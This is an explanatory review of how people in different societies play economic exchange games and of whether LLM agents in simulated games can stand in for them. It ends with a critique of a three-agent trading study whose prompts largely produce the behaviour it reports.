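# Cultural variation in the social behaviour of LLM agents, and why it matters for simulations of exchange

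## Exchange games, culture and language-model agents

Economists and anthropologists often study trade, gifts and cooperation through small games played for real money. For example, two strangers split ten euros, or four people decide how much to pay into a common pot. Trade, gifts and cooperation are forms of social exchange, in which people give and receive things of value, material or not, and expect some return. Researchers now run the same games with large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as the players.

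Simulated players are appealing because they are cheap and quick, and could make studies possible where experiments on people would be "costly, slow, or ethically constrained", in the words of *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026). *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) uses the term "substitution thesis" for the underlying idea that if agents can emulate humans, they may stand in for real participants. Survey researchers have a similar method, the "silicon sample", in which they describe a person's demographics to a model and then ask it the survey questions. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces this method to work by Argyle and colleagues.

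People in different societies play exchange games differently, so the claim that agents behaved like humans is incomplete unless it specifies which humans. An experimenter who recruits students in Zurich knows who the participants are, and critics can point out that they don't represent everyone, but a model used in their place isn't drawn from any particular population. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) requires a model that replaces an individual to match that person's own preferences and beliefs, "rather than just average human likeness". The standard for replacing a whole society should probably be no lower.

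None of this matters if the experimenter only wants to know how AI systems behave, because a departure from human behaviour is then as informative as a match. But a claim about people requires evidence that the AI systems behave as people do. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction.

### What an agent is, and how one turn runs

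An LLM agent is a large language model that an experimenter gives a role, a memory of past moves and a set of actions, and then asks to choose repeatedly. In older computer simulations of society, the programmer wrote each agent's decision rule in advance, such as "cooperate if most of your neighbours did". *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which the program instead sends a language model a description of the situation, and the agent does whatever the reply says. No one writes down the decision rule, so researchers can't simply look it up afterwards.

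*FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source framework for such games, and its procedure is fairly typical. At the start of each round, the program selects the instructions in the agent's language and fills in the payoffs, the round number and the history of play. The experimenter can also include the total number of rounds and a line about the agent's personality. The model receives this prompt and replies. The program finds the chosen option in the reply, calculates the payoff, adds both to the history and starts the next round. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) use the same framework in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* and score a round only after both agents have replied, so neither can react to the other's current move.

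The agent's "memory" is text that the program pastes back in, and the experimenter decides what it contains. The software of Liu and colleagues lets a researcher ask an agent a question and keep the question and answer out of its memory, so that they cannot affect later play.

The wording around the game varies widely. In *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, Leng and Yuan (2023) first tell the model to imagine it is taking part in a lab experiment. They then explain the game and ask for step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. In the next message, they report what the opponent chose and ask again. Han and colleagues' agents instead read a story about a criminal interrogation.

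Many experiments also add a persona, which is text in the prompt describing the agent's identity or disposition. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the persona is a single line, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". A default agent has no persona, so its prompt specifies no culture, nationality or personality.

Experimenters repeat each game many times, often with some randomness in the model's choice of words (controlled by a setting called temperature). Because a hundred runs of one model all sample the same source, the variation between them measures how consistently the model responds to that prompt. It is very weak evidence of how much a hundred people would differ in a human experiment.

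### The games

The dictator game is the simplest. One player, the allocator, receives 10 euros and decides how much to pass to a recipient, who has no say. An allocator who passes 3 euros keeps 7. One who cared only about money would pass nothing. The recipient cannot return anything, so the game is not strictly an exchange, but this makes it a useful baseline for giving.

The ultimatum game adds a veto for the responder. If the proposer offers 3 of the 10 euros and the responder accepts, they get 7 and 3; if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept 1 euro rather than get nothing, and a proposer who knew this would offer no more. Refusing an offer of 3 means giving up 3 euros to make the proposer lose 7. A generous offer might therefore come from kindness or from fear of a refusal, and comparing it with giving in the dictator game helps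 to separate the two.

In the trust game, the first player has 10 euros and can send any part of it to the second. The experimenter triples this amount, and the second player decides how much to send back. If the first player sends 6 euros, the second receives 18. If the second then returns 9, the first player ends with 13 and the second with 9. If the second returns nothing, they end with 4 and 18. Researchers use the amount sent to measure trust and the amount returned to measure trustworthiness.

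The prisoner's dilemma has two players who choose at the same time. In the version that Buscemi and colleagues call conventional, the numbers are penalties, so lower is better:

| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A (defect) | 6 each | you 0, other 10 |
| You choose B (cooperate) | you 10, other 0 | 2 each |

Choosing A always gives you a smaller penalty: 6 instead of 10 if the other player also chooses A, and 0 instead of 2 if they don't. The same is true for the other player, so if both minimise their own penalty, each gets 6 when they could have had 2. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than steady cooperation, because each player's penalty over two rounds is 10 instead of 4.

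Most of the experiments with agents repeat this game, typically for ten rounds, so it matters whether the players know which round is the last. If they do, a self-interested player defects in round ten because there are no later rounds to affect. Since nothing done in round nine can change that, the player has no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People frequently ignore this reasoning, but experimenters still have to record whether they announced the number of rounds.

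A public goods game creates the same conflict within a group. *Culture and cooperation* (Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni, 2010) describes a widely used design in which four players each receive 20 units and decide at the same time how many to contribute. The experimenter adds up the contributions, multiplies the sum by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the four. Each unit contributed earns the group 1.6 but returns only 0.4 to the person who gave it. If everyone gives 20, everyone ends with 32. If three players give 20 and the fourth gives nothing, the free rider ends with 44 and the others with 24. If nobody gives anything, everyone keeps 20.

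In the version with punishment, players see what each player contributed and can then pay to reduce each other's income. Each unit spent takes three units from the target. If each of the three contributors spends 2 units punishing the free rider, the free rider's income drops from 44 to 26, which is less than the 32 that contributing would have brought, and the punishers' incomes drop from 24 to 22. The punishers recover that money only if the free rider contributes more in later rounds, and each of them would do better if the other two paid for the punishment.

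How much one player can punish another varies between experiments. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, used groups of ten in which each player could contribute up to 50 cents and the experimenters doubled the total. A lone defector netted 90 cents a round while everyone else netted 40. Each player who chose to punish added only 10 cents to the fine, so it took four of them to bring the defector down to 50, the amount each player would net if all ten contributed. Punishment therefore required more coordination than in the four-person game, where one player can greatly reduce a defector's earnings.

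### Direct and indirect reciprocity

Direct reciprocity means returning help or harm to the party that gave it. Individuals go by their own experience with the other person (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021, *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*). In the standard theory, this can sustain cooperation if the two are likely enough to meet again. Suppose helping costs the helper c and is worth b to the recipient, and the same two players meet again after each round with probability w. Two players who begin by helping and then copy each other's last move (tit-for-tat) will help each other every time. They can expect 1/(1 − w) rounds, so each collects an average of (b − c)/(1 − w). A player who never helps gets b from such a partner once and nothing afterwards. Reciprocity does better when (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b. If help costs 1 and is worth 3,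 the two must have more than a one-in-three chance of meeting again.

Indirect reciprocity means helping someone because of how that person treated others, usually through reputation. The condition has the same form, q > c/b, where q, the chance of knowing the other's reputation, replaces w. Some researchers use the term more broadly. Leng and Yuan include both a "downstream" form, in which people help others to build a reputation, and an "upstream" form, in which someone who has just received help then helps a third party.

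In agents, both kinds of reciprocity depend on what the program includes in the prompt. An agent whose prompt contains only its own past rounds with its current partner cannot act on reputations, even if the model would otherwise tend toward indirect reciprocity.

### Culture, country and language

In these experiments, culture means the socially learned norms that members of a group share. For example, people learn from those around them whether an offer of 3 out of 10 is decent or insulting. Baum and Richerson define a group's culture by its common practices. Gächter and colleagues define it by beliefs and values that most members hold and pass on "fairly unchanged from generation to generation". Both definitions involve learning from other people over time. An LLM agent has no upbringing, so the sensible question is whether its choices resemble those of a group's members, and why.

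Researchers can't measure culture directly, so they use proxies. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a survey of 90 papers, counts 37 that used a geographical region, 35 that used a language and 17 that used both.

Country is an imperfect proxy for culture. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, object that nations are political units and not culturally homogeneous. Several countries can also share much of a culture, so Gächter and colleagues grouped their participants by cultural area rather than by country, with Boston, Nottingham and Melbourne in one area and Athens and Istanbul in another.

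Language is no better as a proxy for culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a question in Spanish, which might come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Researchers still use language because every prompt is in some language, while any richer description of culture has to be written into the prompt.

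### How culture can enter an agent's choices

Culture most obviously enters a model through its training text. The model learns to predict the next word in that text, so if some societies wrote most of it, their ideas about a fair split will presumably have more influence on the model's predictions. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that agents may inherit and even amplify social biases in the training text. The text may well include published research on these games, in which case an agent could be repeating a published account of how people play.

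After a model's initial training on text, developers use human or written guidance to shape how it answers, a stage called post-training. The people who write the guidance and rate the answers have their own norms about politeness, fairness and selfishness. Leng and Yuan use the phrase "factory settings" for the behaviour that initial training and the company's alignment work jointly produce. An observer watching a default agent play cannot tell which of the two produced its generosity.

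The prompt language, which is the language of the instructions, can differ from the one the agents talk in. Switching it might bring out different norms, because the model learned each language from different writers. But translations are rarely exact, so switching can also change what the instructions mean. The Arabic and Chinese templates that Han and colleagues took from the earlier framework list penalties, as the English one does, but then tell the agent to maximise a reward. The researchers therefore treat their five languages as distinct stimuli and do not attribute differences in cooperation between them to language alone.

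Cultural framing is any deliberate change meant to make an agent act as a member of a given culture. It can be done with a persona that names a nationality or describes a community's customs, a longer profile, or a switch of language. Zhou and colleagues argue that systems which collect cultural facts from text, of the form "in this group, people believe that", mostly collect stereotypes. People anywhere can know that Midwesterners in the US say "pop" for a fizzy drink without having the habit themselves. An agent told to be from some country may be relying on the same kind of second-hand knowledge, and what outsiders write about a people's generosity could be quite wrong about how they divide ten euros.

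Culture can also enter a simulation through the experimenter's own rules, the last route and the one that has least to do with the model. The experimenter decides what the agents may do, what they remember, whether they can talk and whether punishment takes one player or four, and those decisions carry assumptions about what exchange is like. The way replies are recorded also matters. When Han and colleagues' program cannot read a reply, it asks again up to twice and then records a defection. They chose this rule so that errors could only lower the measured rate of cooperation, and they flagged any run in which it applied to more than 2% of decisions. Without such a check, a model that gave unreadable answers more often in one language than in another would look less cooperative in that language, and a reader could mistake the difference for a cultural one.

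## How people in different societies play exchange games

Until the late 1990s, almost everyone who had played the ultimatum game in an experiment was a university student, and students in Pittsburgh, Tokyo and Yogyakarta played it in much the same way. Students most often offer half, their average offer is usually 40–45%, and they refuse an offer of 20% about half the time. In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the game with the Machiguenga, who clear and plant small gardens in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered 26% on average and most often 15%, and they refused one of 21 offers.

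In *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010), Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan coined the term WEIRD for the people who make up most psychology samples, who come from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic societies. They argued that these people are often unusual compared with the rest of the species, which makes them a poor basis for claims about humans in general.

### Fifteen small-scale societies

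One odd result from one field site might have been a fluke. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, report what happened when twelve field researchers played the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies, the Machiguenga included. Three of the societies were foragers, six were slash-and-burn gardeners, four were nomadic herders and two were settled farmers. Altogether 564 pairs played. Each pair played once, neither player knew who the other was, and the money was real. The stake was usually about a day's wage, though three groups divided eight to ten days' wages. A selection of the results shows how far apart the groups were:

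| Group | Average offer | Most common offer | Offers refused | Stake (days' wages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | 50% | test offers only | 10 |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 40% | 0 of 51 | 1 |
| Orma, Kenya | 44% | 50% | 2 of 56 | 1 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 30% | 8 of 30 | 1.4 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 40% | 10 of 25 | 1.4 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 50% | 0 of 70 | 1.2 |
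| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 20% | 13 of 55 | 3 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 15% | 1 of 21 | 2.3 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | 25% | 25% | 0 of 14 | 1 |

Some of these figures are uncertain. The same paper's text gives the range of average offers as 26% to 58%, which doesn't quite match its own table. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports average offers of 51% for the Aché and 27% for the Quichua. It also reports that Quichua responders refused 2 of 13 offers and their neighbours the Achuar refused none, while in the 2005 version the Achuar refused 2 of 15 and the Quichua none. These discrepancies don't change the broad pattern, but anyone who uses the figures as a target for a simulation should say which version they used.

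No society, as a group, played consistently as a pure money-maximiser would, but they departed from that pattern in different ways. Nearly half of the Tsimane offers were at or below 30% of the stake, and responders accepted every one. The Hadza refused 9 of the 21 offers at or below 20%. The Au and Gnau refused offers above half about as often as offers below half, so some responders turned down 6 out of 10 even though refusing left them with nothing.

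The responders' rejection of large offers is less strange given how gifts work in their villages. Accepting a gift there, even an unsolicited one, creates a strong obligation to repay it, possibly at a time or in a form that the giver chooses, and until then the receiver ranks below the giver. People often refuse very large gifts for this reason. In an anonymous one-shot game no one could demand repayment, so the responders seem to have brought the habit, or the anxiety behind it, into a setting where it had no practical use.

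Other groups also played in ways that resembled their everyday customs. The Lamalera hunt whales in large crews and divide the catch into set portions. Aché hunters leave their kill at the edge of camp for others to find and share out. The Hadza share meat too, but they complain about it, and some hunters wait until dark to sneak meat into their shelters. The Machiguenga share and trade little outside the family. These explanations came after the results, and an anthropologist who knows a society well could probably have found a custom to fit different results. Still, some players made the comparison themselves. The Orma called the public goods game "the harambee game", after the collections their communities hold to build a school or a road.

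In an essay on markets and fairness, Henrich points out that the games measure how people treat strangers in brief dealings over cash, and that someone who keeps the money may be putting family and friends first. A low offer to a stranger is therefore not necessarily a sign of selfishness.

A proposer can also make a high offer for selfish reasons. Suppose responders always accept 40% and accept 10% two times in three. Either offer then earns the proposer 60% of the money on average, and a proposer who dislikes risk will choose the safe one. For groups with enough refusals, Henrich and colleagues estimated which offer would have earned the proposer most. The Hadza and the Sangu farmers, both in Tanzania, offered roughly that much. Most other groups offered more, and their dislike of risk would have to be implausibly strong to explain the gap. Selfish proposers might still have made these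 higher offers if they were very pessimistic about refusals.

Recipients in the dictator game cannot refuse an offer, so proposers have no refusal to fear, but only three groups played it. The Tsimane offered an average of 32%, compared with 37% in the ultimatum game, and the Hadza offered 20%, compared with 33%. Fear of refusal therefore seems to explain much more of the Hadza's ultimatum game offers than of the Tsimane's.

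### Market integration and everyday cooperation

Henrich and colleagues tried to explain the differences between groups with two rankings. The first, payoffs to cooperation, reflects how much people's livelihood depends on working with others outside their immediate family. Whale hunters rank high and the Machiguenga low. The second, aggregate market integration, averages three things: how often people buy and sell, how large their settlements are, and how much decision-making happens above the household.

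Groups that ranked higher on either measure made larger offers. An increase of one standard deviation in either ranking was associated with an increase of about half a standard deviation in a group's average offer, and the two rankings together accounted for 47% of the variance between group averages. The 2001 paper, which used a narrower measure of market integration, reports 68%.

The field researchers ranked the groups informally. They stood in a line, and each compared the group they had studied with those of the people next to them, swapping places until nobody needed to move. They did this before the statistical analysis, and they acknowledge in the paper that the rankings are subjective. For a second round of experiments, published in 2010, Henrich and a partly different team instead measured the share of a household's calories that it bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. They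 again found fairer offers where market integration was higher.

In the 2005 data, people who traded more mostly didn't offer more than their neighbours, which is evidence against the idea that individuals learn to be fair to strangers by trading. In six groups, people who worked for wages made offers like everyone else's (the Orma were an exception). Tsimane villages near the market town played no differently from remote ones, although which village people came from did matter. These results would fit a norm that a whole community shares, however much any one member trades. They would also fit the possibility that fair-minded communities find it easier to build markets, and the researchers say they cannot tell which way the causation runs.

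### Did the groups play the same game?

The experiments varied from place to place, partly because the players often could not read and lived far from any laboratory. Some researchers explained the game to a whole group and others to one person at a time. In Lamalera, the players divided packs of cigarettes so that the game would not look like gambling. The researchers there gave responders invented offers averaging 30%, so the refusals don't show how people respond to a typical Lamalera offer. Among the Aché, the experimenter compared the game to sharing out the fat of a hunted animal. The Aché made some of the highest offers, but it is hard to separate the effect of their custom from the effect of being reminded of it.

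Henrich and colleagues give fairly good evidence that differences in ultimatum game offers between societies don't come only from how the experiments were run. Henrich used the same protocol with the Machiguenga, the Mapuche in Chile and students in Los Angeles, and the average offers were 26%, 34% and 48%. In Ecuador, one researcher invited Achuar and Quichua players to the same event, using the name of a local cooperative work party, and paired them at random. The Achuar offered 43% and the Quichua 25%. Both groups had the same invitation and faced the same chance of refusal, so neither can explain the difference. The samples were small, though, with around 15 proposers from each group.

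The size of the stakes affects offers in the ultimatum game only modestly. In *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers, excluding experiments without real money. They found that going from the smallest stake to the largest, relative to national income per person, lowered the share offered by less than six percentage points. Larger stakes also made refusals rarer.

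### Punishing people who contribute more

In the public goods game with punishment, people sometimes punish players who are not free riders. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a four-player version, with 20 tokens each, played by 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups kept the same members for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it.

Suppose three players contribute 15 tokens each and the fourth contributes 5. Each player receives 20 from the pot, so the three have 25 tokens and the fourth has 35. One of the three might well spend 2 tokens to reduce the fourth's total by 6. In antisocial punishment, the fourth player spends 2 tokens to reduce the total of someone who contributed 15 from 25 to 19. Herrmann and colleagues count punishment as antisocial whenever the target contributed as much as the punisher or more.

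Revenge is the most likely motive for antisocial punishment. Players never learned who had punished them, but a free rider could guess it was one of the high contributors. In the combined data from all 16 cities, the more punishment players received in one round, the more they spent on antisocial punishment in the next. Players may also have punished because they disliked do-gooders or wanted to finish ahead of the others.

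Students in all the cities punished free riders, and the differences in how hard they did so were only weakly significant. Antisocial punishment varied far more. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, while in some other cities people punished high contributors as harshly as low ones. Where it was common, punishment did little for cooperation, as the average contributions out of 20 show:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
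|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Melbourne had the lowest contributions of all 16 cities without punishment and was in the middle with it. Students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston under the first set of rules and little more than half as much under the second. It makes no sense to call one of these populations more cooperative than another without saying which rules they were playing under. (Whether LLM agents punish at all is a separate matter, which comes up with default agents.)

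Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries with a weaker rule of law, and in countries where respondents to the World Values Survey were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Both measures describe a whole country, but the players were students at one place in it, so the link is suggestive at best.

### Variation between countries and within them

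Oosterbeek and colleagues object that most cross-cultural experiments use one city per country, so a difference between Pittsburgh and Jerusalem might be no bigger than one between Pittsburgh and New York. They mention two studies that compared American and Japanese players, one in which the Americans offered more and one in which the Japanese did. Switzerland was the only country where Herrmann and colleagues sampled two cities. Contributions with punishment were 16.2 in Zurich and 16.7 in St Gallen, which is reassuring, but this compares only one pair of student populations.

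When Oosterbeek and colleagues grouped their 75 results by world region, they found no significant differences in offers. The average offer was 40%, and responders refused 16% of offers, though Asian responders refused more often than Americans. The meta-analysis includes the 2001 results from the fifteen-society study, and its finding on offers is compatible with them because its regions are very broad. "South America" contains both the Machiguenga and the Aché, and "Asia" combines Japanese students with the Au and Gnau. Averaging over groups like these would hide most of the variation that Henrich and colleagues found.

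Attempts to link play to national cultural traits have had mixed results. Oosterbeek and colleagues found lower offers in countries with more respect for authority, but no effect of individualism or trust. *Meta-analyses in Economic Psychology* (Marini and Ulivieri, 2024) covers the dictator game and two other tasks, and found that individualism did predict outcomes after controlling for economic development and cultural diversity within countries. Doğan and Demirtaş conclude in their review that comparing social groups has given more consistent results than repeating the same experiment in different countries.

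Behaviour can vary as much within a country as between countries. The average ultimatum offer was 40% in the biggest Hadza camp and 27% in the smaller camps, even though people often move between camps. In the dictator game, students usually give 20–30% on average, while other adults in industrialised societies give 40–50%.

The best evidence on this comes from the Global Preference Survey, in which 80,000 people in 76 countries answered questions about reciprocity, trust and other preferences (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018, *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*). The researchers chose questions that had predicted behaviour in paid experiments. For positive reciprocity (returning a kindness), people imagined that they were lost and a stranger had taken them to their destination, and they chose a thank-you present worth between 5 and 30 euros or the local equivalent. They also rated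 their willingness to return a favour. For negative reciprocity, they rated their willingness to take revenge and to punish unfair treatment of themselves or others. For trust, they were asked whether they assume that other people have only the best intentions.

About four in five of the possible comparisons between two countries showed a statistically significant difference on these measures. But differences between countries accounted for only 12% of the variation between individuals in positive reciprocity, 8% in trust and 7% in negative reciprocity. Some of the rest is presumably noise from careless survey answers, which makes differences within a country look bigger than they are. Even so, the answers from different countries overlap a great deal. Average positive reciprocity was half a standard deviation higher in the United States, Canada and Australia than in sub-Saharan Africa, one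 of the larger regional gaps. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a random person from the first group would score higher than a random person from the second less than two-thirds of the time.

The fifteen-society study supports a similar conclusion with a very different set of people. A proposer's group accounted for about 12% of the variance in individual offers, so agents that always play the average of the society they are meant to represent would miss most of the variation.

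The survey is also evidence against treating reciprocity as a single trait. In countries where people were more willing to return favours, they were, if anything, slightly less willing to take revenge, though the correlation was too weak to be statistically significant. Willingness to return favours was much more closely associated with altruism.

### Culture and wording in human play

People also respond to how a game is worded. Henrich and colleagues cite experiments in which students contributed less to a shared pot when the game was described as an investment than when it was described as a social event, though the payoffs were the same. Some cues affect behaviour only in some societies. Reducing anonymity made Chinese students much more cooperative but had no effect on Canadians, and certain changes of framing affected Japanese students but not American ones.

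The Orma illustrate how this might happen. Richer households are supposed to give more to a harambee, and richer Orma did contribute more in the public goods game. In the ultimatum game, which did not remind them of a harambee, wealth made no difference to their offers. They seem to have recognised what kind of situation they were in and followed the rule for it. An agent meant to imitate the Orma would get at least one of the two games wrong if its profile gave it a general level of generosity.

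There is no single human rate of cooperation for LLM agents to match. Agents that contributed 14 of their 20 tokens would resemble students in Melbourne or Chengdu who could punish each other, but they would not resemble students in any of the 16 cities when punishment was unavailable. Groups with similar averages can also behave quite differently. Michigan students and the Tsimane contributed an average of 43% and 54% in one-shot public goods games with slightly different formats, but a third of the students contributed nothing and a quarter contributed everything, while very few Tsimane did either. Researchers who claim that agents cooperate "like humans" therefore need to specify which people they mean and which rules those people played under.

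## A trading society of three agents, run only in English

A general theory of exchange seems to avoid the question of which humans the agents resemble. If people everywhere follow the same basic principles when they give and take, agents that follow those principles resemble everyone. In *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory*, Wang, Zhang and Chen (2025) had three LLM agents trade with one another for ten rounds. They concluded that the theory of the American sociologist George Homans was "well validated" in this small society and that the agents behaved consistently with humans. All the prompts were in English, and the agents had no nationality.

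### Homans' six propositions

Homans (1958), in *Social Behavior as Exchange*, proposed treating social behaviour as an exchange of goods, which can include advice or approval as well as objects. Homans (1974), in *Elementary Forms of Social Behavior*, gives the propositions that Wang and colleagues set out to test:

1. Success: the more often an action brings someone a reward, the more likely they are to repeat it.
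2. Stimulus: if an action brought a reward in certain circumstances, people are more likely to repeat it the more closely the present circumstances resemble those.
3. Value: the more valuable the result of an action is to someone, the more likely they are to take it.
4. Deprivation–satiation: the more often someone has recently received a reward, the less they value another unit of it.
5. Aggression–approval: people who miss a reward they expected, or suffer a punishment they didn't expect, become angry and find aggression more rewarding. People who do as well as they expected, or better, are pleased and more likely to show approval.
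6. Rationality: people choose the action for which the value of the result, multiplied by their estimate of the chance of getting it, is greatest.

Suppose one action has a one-in-four chance of a result worth 3, and another has a one-in-two chance of a result worth 2. The products are 0.75 and 1, so the sixth proposition predicts the second action. Homans regarded this proposition as a summary of the first three. He also admitted that none of the propositions was new and that they might seem obvious.

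The propositions don't specify what people value or what they expect. Homans thought people learn most of their values, and he called it "idle" to generalise about which ones they will hold. He thought people's expectations come from what they have received, or seen others receive, in similar circumstances. A Hadza responder who refuses an offer of 2 out of 10 and a Machiguenga responder who accepts it can therefore both fit the theory, provided they had learned to expect different offers. So agents could obey all six propositions without resembling the members of any particular society.

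Homans applied the same reasoning to fairness. He believed that people in many and probably all societies think rewards should be proportional to each person's contribution, though he said he lacked adequate evidence for this. But they disagree about what counts as a contribution. His example, taken from Aristotle, is the dispute between oligarchs and democrats in Greek cities. Both sides accepted the proportional rule, but the oligarchs counted property and the democrats counted free birth.

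### The trading game

The three agents are Alice, Bob and Carol, and the three resources are A, B and C. Each agent starts with five units of every resource. At the start of each round, Alice receives 15 more units of A, Bob 15 of B and Carol 15 of C. A single unit is worth 1 point, a pair of different resources 4 points, and a set of all three 9 points.

An agent with 10 A, 15 B and 20 C can make ten full sets, worth 90 points. That leaves 5 B and 10 C, which make five pairs worth 20 points. The last 5 C are worth 5 points, so the total is 115.

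These rules make trade very profitable. An agent that never traded would finish the ten rounds with 155 units of its own resource and five of each other resource, worth 195 points. If every agent gave five units to each of the other two in every round, each would finish with 55 full sets, worth 495 points.

Each trading round begins with up to three rounds of talk, in which an agent can propose a swap (such as 2 A for 2 B), accept or reject a proposal, or pass. All the agents can read the discussion. They then decide at the same time how many units to hand over. Their deals are not binding, so Alice can promise Bob 2 A and send him nothing. The program reveals every transfer before the next trading round.

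After each round, the model also updates a text record that the program keeps for each agent. The record states the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, covering what the agent has, what it wants and what it plans to do. It also gives an affinity score for each partner, from 1 (strong negative feelings, for example after a betrayal) to 5 (deep trust). In some experiments the researchers add a persona. A "proself" agent tries to maximise its own gain, while a "prosocial" agent looks for mutual benefit. The researchers can also make an agent more analytical or more reliant on intuition and past experience.

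Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, played all three agents in the main experiments. Wang and colleagues ran each experiment five times, and they list the small number of trials among the study's limitations. A ten-round run cost about $35.

### Results and the instructions behind them

Trades grew larger over the course of the game. Wang and colleagues measured each trade by the total value of what the two sides exchanged, and the median rose from 3.83 in the early rounds to 6.00 in the middle rounds and 6.50 in the last ones. If every unit is worth one, the typical trade went from roughly two units for two to three for three. They attribute the increase to the success proposition, since agents whose trades had gone well went on to make bigger ones.

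However, the agents' prompts included instructions to do this. The prompt for updating their plans describes the early phase as "relationship probing with small trades" and the middle phase as a time for "optimizing complementary resource exchanges". Another prompt includes advice to build trust gradually and begin with small trades when affinity is low. An agent that followed this advice without learning anything from its own trades would also have started small and traded more later.

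The last rounds have the same problem. In the run that Wang and colleagues present as representative, the agents traded less and broke more promises towards the end, which the paper compares to an "endgame effect" in human behaviour. Its reference for the human effect is an essay by the philosopher Theodor Adorno about Samuel Beckett's play *Endgame*. The agents knew which round was the last, and their prompt listed "strategic betrayals" among their options and stated that betrayal is historically more common near the end of a game. The decline in trade also does not appear in the median across runs, which was highest in the final phase.

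Wang and colleagues cite the high median at the end as evidence for the value proposition, arguing that trustworthy agents kept making valuable trades. It would be more convincing to raise the value of trades and see whether the agents made more of them.

The agents' acceptance of proposals fits the satiation proposition more closely. Wang and colleagues compared an agent's holding of a resource with its average holding of all three. Agents accepted 70% of proposals when the resource was scarce and 23% when it was abundant. But the scoring rules alone would lead any agent that counted points to do this. For the agent with 10 A, 15 B and 20 C, another A adds 5 points, another B adds 3 and another C adds 1. Homans' proposition is about people losing their appetite for something they have recently had a lot of, and he thought this happens much less with money, because money can buy so many other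 things. The agents might have become satiated in his sense, but testing this would require a resource worth the same number of points however much of it an agent had.

Broken promises had a large effect. Wang and colleagues sorted them by the value that the other agent failed to deliver:

| Value of the breach | Fall in later exchange |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 33% |
| 5–10 | 65% |
| 10–15 | 97% |

They describe this as proportional punishment and count it as support for the aggression–approval proposition. But Homans meant that angry people want to hurt whoever let them down, and the agents could punish a partner only by trading less or breaking promises. A fall in trade would also follow from Homans's success proposition, because people stop doing things that no longer bring a reward. The paper reports no comparable measurement for the approval half of the aggression–approval proposition.

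The prompts also describe this response. After a broken promise, an agent should limit trades with that partner to one or two units, avoid large proposals until several smaller trades have rebuilt trust, and stop dealing with the partner if the failures continue. Wang and colleagues also report a "positive feedback loop" in which higher affinity led to larger trades and successful trades raised affinity. Much of this loop is built into the simulation. The scoring prompt lists kept promises and unrequested gifts as reasons to raise affinity, and another prompt ends an agent's part in the discussion if its affinity with the others is too low to trade.

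Wang and colleagues report no separate measurements for the stimulus and rationality propositions. They say the agents responded consistently to similar situations and adjusted their strategies to trust and resources, as almost any competent player would.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) suggests a useful test for instructions like these. An instruction is too controlling if the simulation would still run without it but the reported behaviour would probably disappear. The September 2026 version applies this test, along with five others, to 576 simulations of social behaviour. On average, six language models judged 50.6% of the simulations' instructions too controlling. This figure is rough, because the models agreed only moderately with human judges on a sample of the prompts.

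The same paper provides better evidence by repeating experiments with changed instructions. In a simulation of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, and an average of 56% of them ended up believing the story. Without that instruction, the figure was 33%.

Wang and colleagues' game would still run without the advice to start small and to cut trade with promise-breakers, but they don't report a version without it, so we don't know how much of the behaviour would remain. Some of it probably would, because sending resources to a partner who never sends anything back is a bad strategy under these rules. But that would suggest only that the model can play the game sensibly, which is a much weaker claim than that it trades as people do.

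### Prosocial and proself agents

Personas need not fail this test, because *The PIMMUR Principles* allows researchers to make agents selfish to study how selfish agents behave. The agents that Wang and colleagues made prosocial mostly delivered exactly what they had promised and finished with an average of 343.0 points. Those made proself often delivered less than they had promised and averaged 300.3. If these games used the same settings as the main experiment, prosocial agents captured about half of the possible gain from trade and proself agents about a third.

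Wang and colleagues conclude that exchange based on mutual benefit is more stable and efficient. The direction of this result makes sense, given how much the agents could gain from trade. But individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 84.1 for prosocial agents and 108.8 for proself agents. If each type had five runs with three agents, there would be 15 scores per type, and the difference between the averages would be only about 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

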